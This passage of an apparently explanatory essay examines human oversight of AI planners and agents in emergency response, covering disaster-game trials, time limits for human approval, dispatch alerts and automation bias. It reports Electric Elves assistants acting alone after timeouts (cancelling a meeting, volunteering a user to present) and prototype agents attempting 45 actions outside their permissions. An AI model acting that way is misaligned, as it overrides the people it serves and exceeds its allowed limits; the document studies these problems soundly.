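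Players seem to have used their veto mainly to stay with the person beside them, with little sign that they were correcting the planner's information about the cloud. That may still have been sensible. Fischer, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2016) point out in *In-the-loop or on-the-loop?* that players forming a new team need time to find each other and argue about whether to go, which the planner did not account for. Players complied with 21 of the 23 instructions that kept their team together. They complied half the time when they had to form a new team after finishing a task, and 22% of the time when an instruction interrupted a task.

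Rejections also caused problems for people elsewhere on the campus, whose tasks could change repeatedly because of a conversation they had not heard. Fischer and colleagues suggest that the app show players how a rejection affects other teams.

### Moving headquarters into the loop

In the two sessions with the planner, headquarters was on the loop. The planner sent tasks straight to the players' phones, and headquarters could intervene only by sending text messages to everyone. It sent 16 messages about who should do what, and the players acted on five. Fischer and colleagues conclude that headquarters could not effectively override the planner.

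One episode resembles the dispute over the care home. Headquarters suggested that a player run to target 10. Four seconds later, the planner assigned the same player to target 16 with a distant partner. A nearby teammate offered to go to target 10, but the player declined because of the planner's instruction. Headquarters then advised against target 10, and the planner switched the player to target 15 with another distant partner. The player hesitated at the drop-off zone for some time. By the time the two partners met, the planner had given the other one a new task. Headquarters and the planner had both sent reasonable instructions, but the player had no rule for which took priority.

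Fischer and colleagues put headquarters in the loop for two further sessions. Headquarters now decided when to request a plan and had to approve every task before it reached a player. It could edit some assignments and leave the rest to the planner, mark an assignment as "keep" so that re-planning would not change it, or stop a task already under way. Players could still press "reject", but this was now only a request, and headquarters had the final say.

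| Result | On the loop | In the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks sent to players | 51 | 39 |
| Tasks accepted | 24 (47%) | 30 (77%) |
| Tasks completed | 21 (41%) | 28 (72%) |
| Share of targets evacuated | 71.8% | 70% |

Acceptance and completion rose a lot, but the share of targets that the players evacuated did not, partly because the completion rate includes only tasks that were sent. On the loop, the planner sent 51 tasks, including many that players ignored or refused. The players completed 21 of them (41%) and rescued two more targets without an instruction. In the loop, headquarters changed or held back 11 of the planner's 45 proposals before any player saw them, and added five tasks of its own. If those 11 proposals also count, 28 of 50 (56%) ended in a rescue. This is still better than 41%, but the gap is about half as large.

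The players in the loop evacuated more targets, 28 compared with 23, but they had 40 to choose from instead of 32. The higher number might be a real improvement if time was the main limit on both groups, but it might not be if having more targets made it easier to find one nearby. The trials cannot separate these explanations.

They also cannot separate the effect of approval from that of the new software. Players now saw their task on a map instead of reading it as text, and headquarters had an additional person with a dedicated screen for assignments. Fischer and colleagues acknowledge that the interface and differences between the groups may have affected the comparison. They report statistically significant rises in acceptance and completion, but their test treats each task as independent, even though all the tasks came from a handful of sessions. The on-the-loop sessions also appear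 to be the same two that Ramchurn and colleagues reported, since the totals and several quoted messages match. If so, the two publications do not independently confirm each other.

Coordination still improves when crews carry out more of their instructions, because headquarters then has a better idea of where everyone is going. But the trials do not show that human approval saved more targets.

Two episodes show that the outcome depended heavily on the particular edit. In one, two players were already walking to a target, but because they had not both pressed "accept", the planner proposed a new one. The person at headquarters noticed, clicked "keep" and requested another plan. The correction took 24 seconds, and the players never knew anything had happened.

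In the other, the person at headquarters called the planner's first proposal "stupid" and replaced three of its four targets with the ones closest to the cloud, intending to collect the far ones first. The players completed only one of the three. Headquarters cancelled two assignments, and two players "died" while attempting a rescue from the cloud. The edit took effect as intended, and only headquarters could see the whole cloud, so neither a faulty control nor an incomplete view of the cloud explains the result. Fischer and colleagues suggest that the planner could simulate an edited plan and warn about its likely consequences before anyone approves it.

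In this episode, the person who made the edit was safe at headquarters, while the players who bore the risk had a weaker right to reject and could only ask for a different task. A real fire service would have to decide whether a crew's refusal on safety grounds should also be treated only as a request.

### Planning for rejections in advance

The planner that Ramchurn and colleagues describe did not account for possible rejections, and had to find a new plan after each one. In *Agile Planning for Real-World Disaster Response*, Wu, Ramchurn and colleagues (2015) gave the planner a model of how likely each group of players is to refuse a given plan, and a penalty for each refusal. The planner can then choose a plan that people are more likely to accept over one that would be better if they accepted it.

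In the example with four players, suppose they have a 50% chance of accepting the 13-point plan and a 90% chance of accepting the 11-point plan. Each refusal loses 3 points to delay, and for simplicity everyone accepts whichever plan comes second. Offering the 13-point plan first yields 0.5 × 13 + 0.5 × (11 − 3) = 10.5 points on average, while offering the 11-point plan first yields 0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × (13 − 3) = 10.9 points. The planner should therefore offer the 11-point plan first, even though it has the lower score.

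This becomes difficult with a full team, because any combination of players might refuse, and more than once. Wu and colleagues calculate that with eight players and a limit of three refusals each, the number of situations grows by a factor of 6,561. Their method uses two passes. The planner first searches for good plans as if everyone would obey. It then works backwards through the results, adds what would happen after refusals, and lowers the value of steps that people would probably reject. Fischer and colleagues say the planner in their own trials already used two such passes, so the two accounts of the on-the-loop sessions differ on this point.

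In simulations, this method scored at least 28 points more, out of a possible 170, than a planner that started again after every refusal, and it needed less computing time. Wu and colleagues also ran two pilots with eight people each. With ordinary re-planning, the players rejected eight plans and completed 75% of the tasks in 19 minutes. With the new method, they rejected none and completed 80% in 17 minutes. Each method was tested with only one group, so the pilots could not be statistically conclusive, and Wu and colleagues do not present them as such.

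The fall from eight rejections to none is hard to interpret as evidence about human control. Wu and colleagues trained the refusal model on earlier trials, and the new plans tended to keep teams together, so the players may have had less to object to. But an agency that counts overrides to check whether its staff are paying attention would also count none if the staff had stopped reading the plans.

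Such a planner may also learn to avoid tasks that are unpopular but necessary. If crews often refuse the long drive to an isolated farm, the planner may propose it less often, although nobody decided that the farm matters less. The strength of this effect depends partly on the penalty assigned to a refusal. Whoever sets that penalty has some control over which households get help, so it is one of the settings for which a county should name a responsible person.

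The limit on refusals needs similar care. In the model, a player who has reached the limit can no longer refuse, which is a reasonable mathematical simplification because people in earlier trials did not refuse endlessly. But if real crews were limited to three refusals, a fourth would be ignored even if the crew was warning that a bridge was unsafe.

### Writing down who has which power

The disputes over the care home and target 10 were hard to resolve partly because nobody had written down whose instruction took precedence. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a template for recording this, which divides oversight into layers. People in the real-time layer correct individual outputs, while those in the systemic layer look for patterns over weeks and may have the system retrained. Those in the compliance layer check whether the organisation follows the rules.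 For each layer, the organisation describes the overseers' skills, authority and responsibilities, how they decide to intervene, and who they escalate problems to.

Gaube and colleagues tested the template on four fields, of which air traffic control is the closest to emergency response. In their example, a controller can accept a recommendation, override it, modify it, ask a pilot or supervisor to verify it, temporarily disable certain AI functions, or escalate the problem. Controllers make immediate decisions within their own sector of airspace, and supervisors look across sectors.

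Even this careful example leaves some room for dispute about who can switch a system off. One entry lets both controllers and supervisors disable malfunctioning systems, while another has supervisors decide when to switch systems on and off. Perhaps controllers can disable single functions and supervisors the whole system, but a controller in a hurry should not have to work that out. The template did expose a similar problem in hiring, where two people were formally responsible for oversight and each might have left it to the other.

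Gaube and colleagues did not apply the template to crisis response. For the flooded county, an entry might list the duty officer as able to reject, edit or pause evacuation recommendations in every zone, but not to change an ambulance crew's task. It might also name the ambulance supervisor as the person the officer calls if they disagree, and a deputy who takes over if the officer does not answer. This would have helped with the care home, but it would help less with the volunteer who started coordinating forty people at ten o'clock, because nobody could have listed that person in advance. Air traffic control also has fixed sectors and trained staff, which a flood response can only partly imitate.

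### Letting people offer tasks

In AtomicOrchid, the planner proposed tasks and people then refused some of them. *From Task Allocation to Risk Clearing* (Vassiliades, 2026) proposes the reverse order. People, robots and software would first offer the tasks they can do and state the risks, and a central program, the clearinghouse, would then choose among the offers. For example, a medic who did not offer to enter a smoke-filled stairwell would not have to refuse that task later.

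In one of Vassiliades's examples, somebody needs a survey of a stairwell in a damaged building within six minutes. A drone offers to do it, and its offer includes a predicted 90% chance of success, an 82% chance of finishing on time, and a warning about smoke. The clearinghouse might choose a fast but riskier drone and keep a slower, safer ground robot as a backup. Afterwards it compares the prediction with the result, and over time it can require larger safety margins from overconfident participants.

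The clearinghouse chooses between offers by scoring each one as its expected benefit minus λ times its risk, so a higher λ makes the system more cautious. Suppose a drone's offer has a benefit of 10 and an 18% risk of missing the deadline, while a robot's offer has a benefit of 8 and a 5% risk. If λ is 10, the drone scores higher, 8.2 to 7.5. If λ is 20, the robot scores higher, 7.0 to 6.4. Changing λ could therefore reassign many tasks at once, which makes it more powerful than editing any single assignment. Vassiliades suggests a higher λ in a "Code Red" emergency, but does not say who should be allowed to change it.

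No experiment has yet tested the proposal, and it may suit machines better than people. A drone's manufacturer can estimate the chance of finishing on time from hundreds of flights, while a medic who has to state a probability on the way to a collapsed building will probably guess. Vassiliades suggests that a tablet or wearable device could translate a medic's actions into offers, and that people should still be able to question or override their assignments. In simpler versions, the clearinghouse would estimate the risks from past results, so the medic would not have to guess but would also lose the chance to say beforehand that conditions are unusual.

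## How long the system should wait for a person

When the duty officer is on the phone, the software could send the zone 4 alert at once, hold it until the call ends, or wait a few minutes for an answer and then do something else. For the third option, somebody has to decide how long it waits and what it does afterwards.

In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2002), Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe developed a general method for deciding how long a system should wait for a person. They did so after their own office assistant, Electric Elves, had first waited too long and then not long enough. Electric Elves gave each member of a research group at the University of Southern California a software agent called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user for presentations. Friday learned from its user's past choices when to act and when to ask.

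In the first version, if the software assistant Friday asked its user for a decision and got no reply, it waited indefinitely while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers then set a limit of five minutes, after which Friday acted on its own. When the time ran out, one assistant cancelled the group's weekly research meeting, and another volunteered its user for a presentation he did not want to give. A third delayed a single meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

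Five minutes was a poor limit partly because reply times varied so much. On average, users took five minutes to answer at their desks, about an hour on a handheld device, and two days to decide whether they wanted to present. If replies are equally likely to arrive at any moment, 63% of users at their desks would answer within five minutes, but only 8% of those on a handheld device would.

Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed limit with a *transfer-of-control strategy*, a planned sequence of steps for passing a decision between people and software. They write H(5)A for "ask the human, wait up to five minutes, then let the agent decide". A strategy can also include steps that allow more time for a decision, written D. In the flood, the software might ask the officer, send buses to the edge of zone 4 so that a later evacuation would take less time, keep waiting for an answer, and finally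 send the alert itself.

### A rule for one officer and one system

To compare strategies, Scerri and colleagues calculate the expected value of each one. For every moment at which a decision could come, they take the quality of the decision, subtract the cost of having waited until then, and weight the result by the probability of a decision at that moment:

Expected value = ∫ P(t) × (Q(t) − W(t)) dt

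Here Q(t) depends on who has control at time t, and W(t) is the total cost of waiting until then.

A simple case gives a rule that a county could calculate by hand. Suppose the officer's decision is worth Qh and the machine's is worth Qa. Replies arrive at a constant rate r per minute, and waiting costs w(t) per minute, which is the slope of W(t). If nobody has answered by minute t, the software can wait a further short time dt. The chance of a reply in that time is r × dt, and a reply improves the decision by Qh − Qa. Waiting is therefore worth r(Qh − Qa)dt and costs w(t)dt, so the software should wait while

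r(Qh − Qa) > w(t).

If the harm per minute of delay keeps rising, the time limit is the moment when the harm from waiting another minute equals the benefit, because waiting never becomes worthwhile again after that.

Suppose the officer's decisions score 0.95 on average and the machine's 0.80, where 1 is a perfect decision, and w(t) = 0.005t. On a normal night, the officer takes an average of 4 minutes to reply, so r is 0.25. The left side is 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375, which equals 0.005t at 7.5 minutes. The chance of a reply by then is 1 − e^(−7.5/4), or about 85%.

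On the night of the flood, the officer is overloaded and takes 12 minutes on average to answer. The left side falls to 0.0125 and the limit to 2.5 minutes. The officer answers in time in only 19% of cases, and the software decides the other 81%. The county's policy and written procedures are the same on both nights.

The shorter limit is correct given these numbers. If the county kept the 7.5-minute limit during the flood, the officer would decide 46% of cases, but the delays would lose 0.094 on average and the better decisions would gain only 0.070, so the county would do better not to ask the officer at all. The rule protects residents from delay, but it gives the officer the least control on the night when the decisions matter most. To notice this loss of control, a county has to record the share of cases that people decide, and somebody has to check it during the emergency.

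The officer also replies more slowly as more systems, such as the hospital's bed-allocation software and the volunteers' message-sorting bot, send requests to the same desk. Software that follows this rule would then shorten its limit for evacuations because of requests from organisations that have nothing to do with evacuations.

### Who sets the numbers

Small changes in the inputs can move a large share of the decisions from people to software.

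| Situation | Time limit | Decided by a person |
|---|---|---|
| Normal night | 7.5 minutes | 85% |
| Officer takes 12 minutes to reply | 2.5 minutes | 19% |
| Normal night, machine rated 0.90 instead of 0.80 | 2.5 minutes | 46% |
| Normal night, waiting costs twice as much | 3.75 minutes | 61% |

The machine's rating would probably come from the supplier, who has a commercial reason to be optimistic. The officer's rating is hard to get because few agencies score their staff's decisions, and staff may object if they start. Reply times are easier because the software can log them. How heavily to count a delay is mostly a value judgement. Someone has to weigh a minute's delay for several thousand people against the quality of a decision, and engineers can't look up the answer. Elected officials or emergency managers are the obvious people to set this weight, but in practice it may be a default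 value they never see.

The rule also assumes that an officer who has been silent for seven minutes is as likely to answer in the next minute as in the first. The software should give up sooner if a long silence usually means the radio has failed, and wait longer if it usually means the officer is about to finish a phone call. The rule treats Qh as constant too, but the officer may make worse decisions in a hurry.

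The time limit also depends on how the penalty for waiting grows. If every minute adds the same penalty, there is no time limit. At 0.01 per minute, for example, the software should wait indefinitely for an officer who takes 12 minutes on average and never ask one who takes 20. Scerri and colleagues point out that waiting indefinitely can be right even when the total penalty could become high, because at each moment the expected penalty for waiting further is still low.

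The researchers used their method around the clock for several months and report that it made consistently sensible choices over many thousands of decisions. Those decisions were about meetings, and the worst result was a wasted afternoon. Some users still wanted more say over when Friday asked them, so the researchers let users set constraints that forbade or required an action. A county could similarly forbid software from ordering a hospital evacuation by itself, whatever the result of its calculation.

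Current AI agents would need a more detailed model than this. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests that transfer-of-control rules could set when an agent acts, asks for information, seeks authorisation or returns control. The models would have to include uncertainty about what the agent's tools will do, whether an action is reversible, what the agent is allowed to do, and whether a person is available. Reversibility is probably the most important addition for a flood, because the simple rule treats a wrong alert and a wrong bus assignment alike when they have the same average score, even if only one of them can be undone.

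### Buying time

Sending the buses early makes waiting less harmful. Suppose that with the buses already at the edge of zone 4, the first five minutes of waiting do no harm, and the harm then rises as before. On the overloaded night, the waiting limit rises from 2.5 to 7.5 minutes, and the share of cases that the officer decides rises from 19% to 46%. This is worth about 0.046 on the same scale as before, so the county should send the buses early if the cost of doing so is lower than that.

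Scerri and colleagues found that such steps help most when people reply neither very quickly nor very slowly. The flood example follows the same pattern. The buses are worth only about 0.005 if the officer usually answers within a minute, because the answer would have come anyway, and about 0.012 if the officer takes an hour on average, because the answer will probably not come even with the extra time.

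The best number of these steps depends on the situation. Friday's 50 short delays annoyed people more than one longer delay would have, because the software chose each step without planning ahead. In an emergency, residents who receive a fifth message telling them to get ready may stop packing.

### When asking a person made things worse

The calculation so far assumes that the person decides better than the machine. Schurr, Marecki and colleagues (2005) tested this assumption in *The DEFACTO System*, using a firefighting simulation built to train incident commanders. Police and fire officials in the Los Angeles area saw demonstrations of the simulation and liked it. In the experiments, three volunteers played the commander, and the paper does not describe them as fire officers.

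Several buildings in a simulated city were on fire, and the fires spread unless fire engines contained them quickly. A software agent controlled each engine. The researchers compared four ways to assign engines to fires:

- the team of agents made every assignment;
- the volunteer made every assignment;
- each agent tried alone and passed the tasks it could not do immediately to the volunteer;
- a task went through the whole team of agents before it reached the volunteer.

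They ran each arrangement with 4, 6 and 10 engines. Each volunteer completed 27 runs of 15 minutes, three for each number of engines in each arrangement that involved a person.

With 4 engines, the arrangements that involved a person saved more buildings than the agents alone. With 10 engines, the agents alone did better than every other arrangement for two of the three volunteers. The 10-engine result contradicted earlier work by some of the same researchers, which had concluded that human involvement always helped.

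When the agents and a volunteer shared the work, two of the volunteers saved fewer buildings with 6 engines than with 4. The agents alone did better with more engines, so the extra engines alone don't explain the drop. Schurr and colleagues found that these two volunteers had sent fewer engines to each fire, which makes a fire harder to put out.

The researchers ruled out fewer instructions from the volunteers as the cause, because the totals for 4 and 6 engines were similar. The totals were similar in only three of the four cases, though. In the fourth, where tasks went through the whole team first, one volunteer's assignments fell from 116 to 58, so that person may have struggled to keep up as well as spreading the engines too thinly.

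*The Future of Disaster Response*, a companion paper by Schurr, Marecki and colleagues on the same experiments, offers a model of why the advantage shifts. A person makes better strategic choices than the agents but starts later, and can direct only a limited number of engines well. Adding engines beyond that number helps the agents more than the person. The model predicts that the curves will flatten and eventually cross, but not the dip at 6 engines.

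Three volunteers are too few to show where the curves would cross for other people. The fires also started in the same places in all 27 runs, so the volunteers could learn the scenario, which would have made them look better than they would in a new emergency. One clear counterexample is still enough to show that adding a person to a decision can make the outcome worse. An agency therefore cannot assume that the officer's Qh is above the machine's Qa for every kind of decision.

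Schurr and colleagues suggest testing a person with a few engines first and using the result to choose an arrangement for larger teams. In a training tool this is harmless. In a live emergency centre, software would ask some officers less often because of their test scores, and those officers might never learn why. The number of buildings saved also doesn't reflect other reasons for asking a person, such as their legal authority to order people out of their homes.

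*RIAACT* (Schurr, Marecki and Tambe, 2008) describes a later system that handles disagreement between a person and software agents under a fixed deadline. It assumes that a person takes about 3 seconds to decide and an agent about half a second. In its worked example, the software should leave a decision with the person if more than 3.6 seconds remain before the deadline, and otherwise pass it to the agents. If the agents judge the person's decision to be harmful and there is enough time, they can try to resolve the disagreement before anyone carries the decision out.

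Schurr and colleagues tested this method in the DEFACTO simulation, with 50 runs for each setting. The method saved more buildings than always accepting or always rejecting the disputed decisions, although its advantage shrank as disagreements took longer to resolve. The person was also simulated, and the designers chose how fast that person answered and how often the agents' objections were useful. The test therefore shows that the method works if those assumptions hold.

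### What happens when time runs out

A time limit needs a default for when nobody answers. The usual choices are to act on the recommendation, do nothing, or escalate the decision to another person.

If the software acts, the request for approval becomes a right of veto, because silence has the same effect as a yes. The officer is in the loop for the first few minutes and on the loop afterwards. This makes sense when delay would do more harm than a mistake, or when a dispatcher can easily reverse the action. (Earthquake warnings are an extreme case, as there may be only seconds before the shaking and no time to ask.)

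Doing nothing guarantees that no unapproved order goes out, which makes it seem the more cautious default. But it leaves residents in the same position as if the officer had rejected the evacuation, when the officer may not have seen the proposal. The first version of Friday had this default, and it left colleagues waiting in a meeting room. The consequences would be worse in zone 4, where residents would be waiting in ground-floor bedrooms.

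Escalation keeps the decision with people if the next person is free. Schurr and colleagues describe a strategy in which an agent tries first, then one person, then another. Suppose the software passes the overloaded officer's request to a deputy after 2.5 minutes, and the deputy decides equally well and replies in 4 minutes on average. The rule then gives the deputy until minute 7.5, and people decide about 77% of the cases instead of 19%. But if the flood has slowed the deputy's replies to 12 minutes as well, the deputy's limit is also minute 2.5, which has already passed. The second case seems quite likely in a large emergency, and escalating everything then only moves the queue to another person. Even with a free deputy, the chain has to end somewhere, so the county must still choose between acting and doing nothing at the last step.

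The county does not need the same default for everything. It might choose these:

| Recommendation | Default if nobody answers | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Send a boat to a reported rooftop | Act | A dispatcher can recall the boat |
| Order zone 4 to evacuate | Ask the deputy, then act if the river is above an agreed level | Both delay and a false alarm can cost lives |
| Cut the power to a street | Do nothing and keep asking | Residents may depend on medical equipment |

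Even these choices depend on circumstances. Recalling the boat is easy while the radio works, and keeping the power on becomes dangerous once water reaches the sockets. The screen should at least show the officer which default applies and how much time is left, since an officer will treat a pending evacuation very differently depending on whether they think silence means "no" or "yes".

### Deciding before the emergency

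People can also make the decision months earlier. In forecast-based humanitarian funding, an aid organisation and its donors agree that if a forecast passes a threshold, money goes out immediately for actions they have already planned, such as giving families cash before a flood. The trigger works the same way whether the forecast comes from an AI model or a conventional one. Nobody has to approve the payment on the day, because people exercise control in advance by choosing the threshold, the data and the actions.

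Suppose a payout costs $200,000 and avoids $800,000 of losses if the flood comes. Paying is worthwhile, on average, when the probability of a flood is above 200,000/800,000, or 25%. If the organisation pays out on ten forecasts of 30%, it spends $2 million and can expect to avoid $2.4 million of losses, but about seven of the ten payouts will not be followed by a flood. A donor who dislikes paying for floods that do not come might insist on a threshold of 60%, and families with a 30% or 50% risk would then get nothing in advance. The choice of threshold affects more people than any single override, and the families may have had no part in it.

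Supporters of these triggers argue that a fixed rule is more transparent than a committee and harder to manipulate for political reasons. It also avoids relying on a busy officer, because the people who set the threshold had time to think. But conditions may change after they set it. If forecasters adopt a new model that tends to give higher probabilities, the same 25% threshold will release money more often. And if a gauge breaks, the rule may pay out, or fail to, because of a reading that everyone in the region knows is wrong.

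Somebody therefore needs the power to stop or start a payout by hand. If a minister can do so for any reason, the political bargaining returns. A narrower power might work better. For example, a named official could intervene only when the data is faulty, and would have to give a written reason.

The county could use the same approach for part of its evacuation plan. In the summer, officials could agree that if the upstream gauge passes 4.2 metres at night and no officer has answered for five minutes, the system sends the alert for zone 4. This suits a river that has flooded before and has a reliable gauge, but it would help little with a chemical leak that nobody had planned for.

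### A proposed window for approving evacuations

*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes an emergency response system designed for that kind of surprise. AI agents sort reports, allocate vehicles and assess damage, with fixed limits on what each agent may do. In the paper's example, the agents detect a chemical release and the system adds an agent for hazardous materials. The agents eventually recommend evacuating several city blocks.

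Routine dispatches continue without approval, but a person must always approve evacuation orders. The software holds the order and shows the incident commander the assessments behind it, the rules that required approval and the reasons for the recommendation. The commander has a "bounded response window appropriate to the time pressure". In the example, the commander approves the order and adds another block to it.

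Luo and Leon-Garcia report no test of this proposal by an emergency service. An agency that adopted it would have to decide how many minutes count as "appropriate" and what happens by default when they run out. Under the rule for one officer and one system, the wait would be shortest when the danger is growing fastest, as in a chemical release in a damaged building, when the commander would also have the most to read.

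Luo and Leon-Garcia built a prototype with some of these features. They ran the emergency scenario 50 times, with an average of 4.3 approval requests per run. In 25 of the runs, they showed every agent all of the system's tools. The agents attempted 45 actions outside their permissions, and the software blocked all of them. This is encouraging evidence that software can enforce limits on agents and reliably hold an order until it is approved.

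The prototype does not show how well people would use the window, because a script approved every request. Luo and Leon-Garcia acknowledge that this does not test realistic human judgement or response times. They also warn that reviews can get worse when requests are too frequent or leave too little time. A commander with a few minutes to check a chain of assessments by several agents could face both problems.

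## What time pressure does to the person who checks the AI

A commander who checks an AI's recommendation in a hurry can approve an evacuation that nobody needs or reject one that would save lives. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls accepting incorrect advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance.

An agency that records only how often its staff agree with the software cannot tell how often they follow bad advice or ignore good advice. An officer who accepts everything follows all of the bad advice and ignores none of the good, and an officer who rejects everything does the reverse. Reducing one failure can increase the other, which is a problem for several remedies that researchers have tried.

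*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides automation bias into commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice despite contrary evidence, and omission errors, in which they fail to act because the system did not prompt them. The 30 rescue requests that the county's filter hid would lead to omission errors. Most experiments on advice don't cover omission errors because they study how people respond to a recommendation, and in these cases the system doesn't give one.

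Wrong advice can mislead even experts who are not in a hurry. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the very experienced ones, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

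### The Copenhagen trial

When someone's heart stops, a bystander always makes the call, and the dispatcher has to recognise the cardiac arrest from the caller's description. The dispatcher can then send help and talk the caller through chest compressions. Between September 2018 and December 2019, a machine learning model analysed calls to Copenhagen's emergency medical service and estimated the likelihood of cardiac arrest every second. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested whether the model's alerts helped dispatchers recognise cardiac arrests.

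The dispatchers were nurses and paramedics with six weeks of training in handling emergency calls. When the estimate passed a threshold, the software randomly showed or suppressed a conspicuous alert on the dispatcher's main screen. A dispatcher who saw an alert could ignore it or immediately send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician. The main analysis covered 654 flagged calls in which the Danish cardiac arrest registry later confirmed an arrest.

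Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 arrests (93.1%) when they saw the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when they did not. Chance could explain this difference (P = .15). Dispatchers took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest in both groups, and started giving chest compression instructions in 65% of calls with alerts and 62% of calls without.

The model had flagged all of these arrests, on average about 20 seconds before the dispatchers recognised them. In 22 calls, the dispatcher did not recognise the arrest even though a correct alert was on the screen.

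The trial does not rule out a modest benefit from the alerts. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.6 percentage points worse to 6.8 points better. Blomberg and colleagues had planned for 712 calls, enough to detect a difference of 10 points. But dispatchers without alerts missed only 9.5% of the arrests, so the difference could not have reached 10 points even if dispatchers had followed every alert. The same dispatchers handled calls with and without alerts, and may have learned from the alerts they saw. The servers were too small, so the model processed only 75% of the calls, although the outages affected calls with and without arrests equally.

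The trial also cannot show that time pressure made dispatchers ignore alerts, because every call was urgent and there was no group under less pressure for comparison. The alerts themselves could also explain why dispatchers ignored them.

### What an alert was worth at the desk

Over all the calls it processed, the model's sensitivity was 85.0%, compared with 77.5% for the dispatchers. But only 17.8% of its alerts were right, compared with 55.8% of the dispatchers' own suspicions. The cause is mostly arithmetic, as only about 66 of every 10,000 calls concerned a cardiac arrest. The error rates that Blomberg and colleagues report imply roughly these numbers:

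| Per 10,000 calls | Dispatchers | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests found, out of 66 | 51 | 56 |
| False alarms | 40 | 258 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 56% | 18% |

The model raised a false alarm in only 2.6% of calls without an arrest, but there were so many such calls that dispatchers saw four to five false alerts for each true one. The software displayed about five alerts a day across the whole centre.

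If dispatchers had acted on every alert, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests, 22 in the group that saw the alerts and 32 in the group that didn't. They would also have sent 1,519 more ambulances on a full cardiac arrest response, raising the total dispatched by 2.7%. The increase is small partly because about two thirds of the patients whose calls triggered false alerts got that full response anyway.

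This works out at 28 extra ambulances for each extra arrest recognised, so when a dispatcher disagreed with the model, the model was right only about once in 29 times. These figures are approximate because the two counts come from slightly different sets of calls. A dispatcher could reasonably learn from this to distrust the alerts, but then 54 people's cardiac arrests would go unrecognised during the call.

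Whether 28 ambulances are worth one recognised arrest depends on how many are free. They might well be worth it on an ordinary day in Copenhagen, but on the night of a flood each one could leave somebody else waiting. Recognising 54 more arrests would also save far fewer than 54 lives. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* (Puticiu, Pop and colleagues, 2025) cites survival rates of 3% to 20% in registries around the world.

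Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022), in *To explain or not to explain?*, used four workshops, which included two of the people behind the system, to look for reasons for the dispatchers' behaviour. They suggest that the many false alerts reduced trust. The alert also showed neither a confidence level nor the part of the conversation that had triggered it, so a dispatcher could not easily judge whether it was right. Both explanations are plausible, but neither the workshops nor the trial tested them.

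### Later studies of dispatch AI

Few researchers have followed up on the Copenhagen trial by testing alerts with working dispatchers. Silva, Pretto and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, found 59 studies of AI in cardiac arrest care. Only three concerned recognising an arrest or activating the emergency response, and Blomberg led two of them.

Most other evidence compares the software with dispatchers and does not test how they work together. Puticiu and colleagues describe an observational study of 851 calls about cardiac arrests, in which a model identified 36% of the arrests within the first minute and dispatchers identified 25%. The model was 28 seconds faster on average. Their review also says the Copenhagen trial "validated" real-time support, which overstates a difference that was not statistically significant. Li, Shi and colleagues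 published another model in *Predicting Critical Outcomes in Suspected Cardiopulmonary Emergencies Using Dispatch Narratives* (August 2026), but they tested it only on past records from a Chinese emergency service.

*Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial with a more encouraging result. The trial covered 1,245 situations in which at least two low-priority patients were waiting when an ambulance became free. The dispatcher selected the patients and pressed a button. In a randomly chosen half of these situations, the software then marked the patient at highest risk and showed whether its confidence was high or low. The dispatcher discussed the choice with the nurses who had taken the calls before sending the ambulance.

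The ambulance went to the sickest patient, judged by vital signs that the crew measured later, in 68.3% of situations with the tool and 62.5% without it. The result only just reached statistical significance (odds ratio 1.28, 95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.63, P = .047). Spangler and colleagues stopped the study before reaching their planned 1,500 situations because one of the researchers had to include it in a doctoral thesis.

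The Swedish tool's advice was probably easier to use than Copenhagen's. Dispatchers got it when they asked for it, and they had to decide only which waiting patient should go first, not whether an alarm was false. But these were low-priority patients, and staff had time to talk. The trial also did not test the parts of the design separately, so it cannot show which of them helped.

### Experiments that change the time limit

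To isolate the effect of time pressure, researchers have to give people different amounts of time for the same task. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) did this with online participants who prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens. Working out the best medicine from an alien's symptoms and a list of rules took about a minute. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a correct but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time.

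Some participants saw the recommendation immediately, while others had to answer first and could then change their answer. In the main experiment, half of the 316 participants worked with a countdown for the whole session and a 60-second timer for each alien, though they could take longer.

| | No time pressure | Time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 66% | 51% |
| Accuracy, advice first | 77% | 74% |
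| Accuracy, own answer first | 79% | 76% |
| Bad advice followed, advice first | 41% | 59% |
| Bad advice followed, own answer first | 36% | 44% |
| Seconds per alien, advice first | 76 | 41 |
| Seconds per alien, own answer first | 79 | 55 |

When the advice came first, time pressure increased the share of bad advice that people followed from 41% to 59% (P = .008). Bad advice here includes recommendations of inferior medicines, so not every case was a serious error. Under time pressure, accuracy fell by 3 points with AI and 15 points without it, although each group without AI had only about 20 people. Relying more on the AI was therefore a fairly sensible response to time pressure, even though people accepted more of its mistakes.

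In an earlier experiment, Swaroop and colleagues had 159 people alternate between periods with and without timers, and found no significant increase in over-reliance under time pressure (P = .13). They noticed that people kept up the faster pace after the timers disappeared. If dispatchers do the same, a quiet hour after a rush may not restore careful checking.

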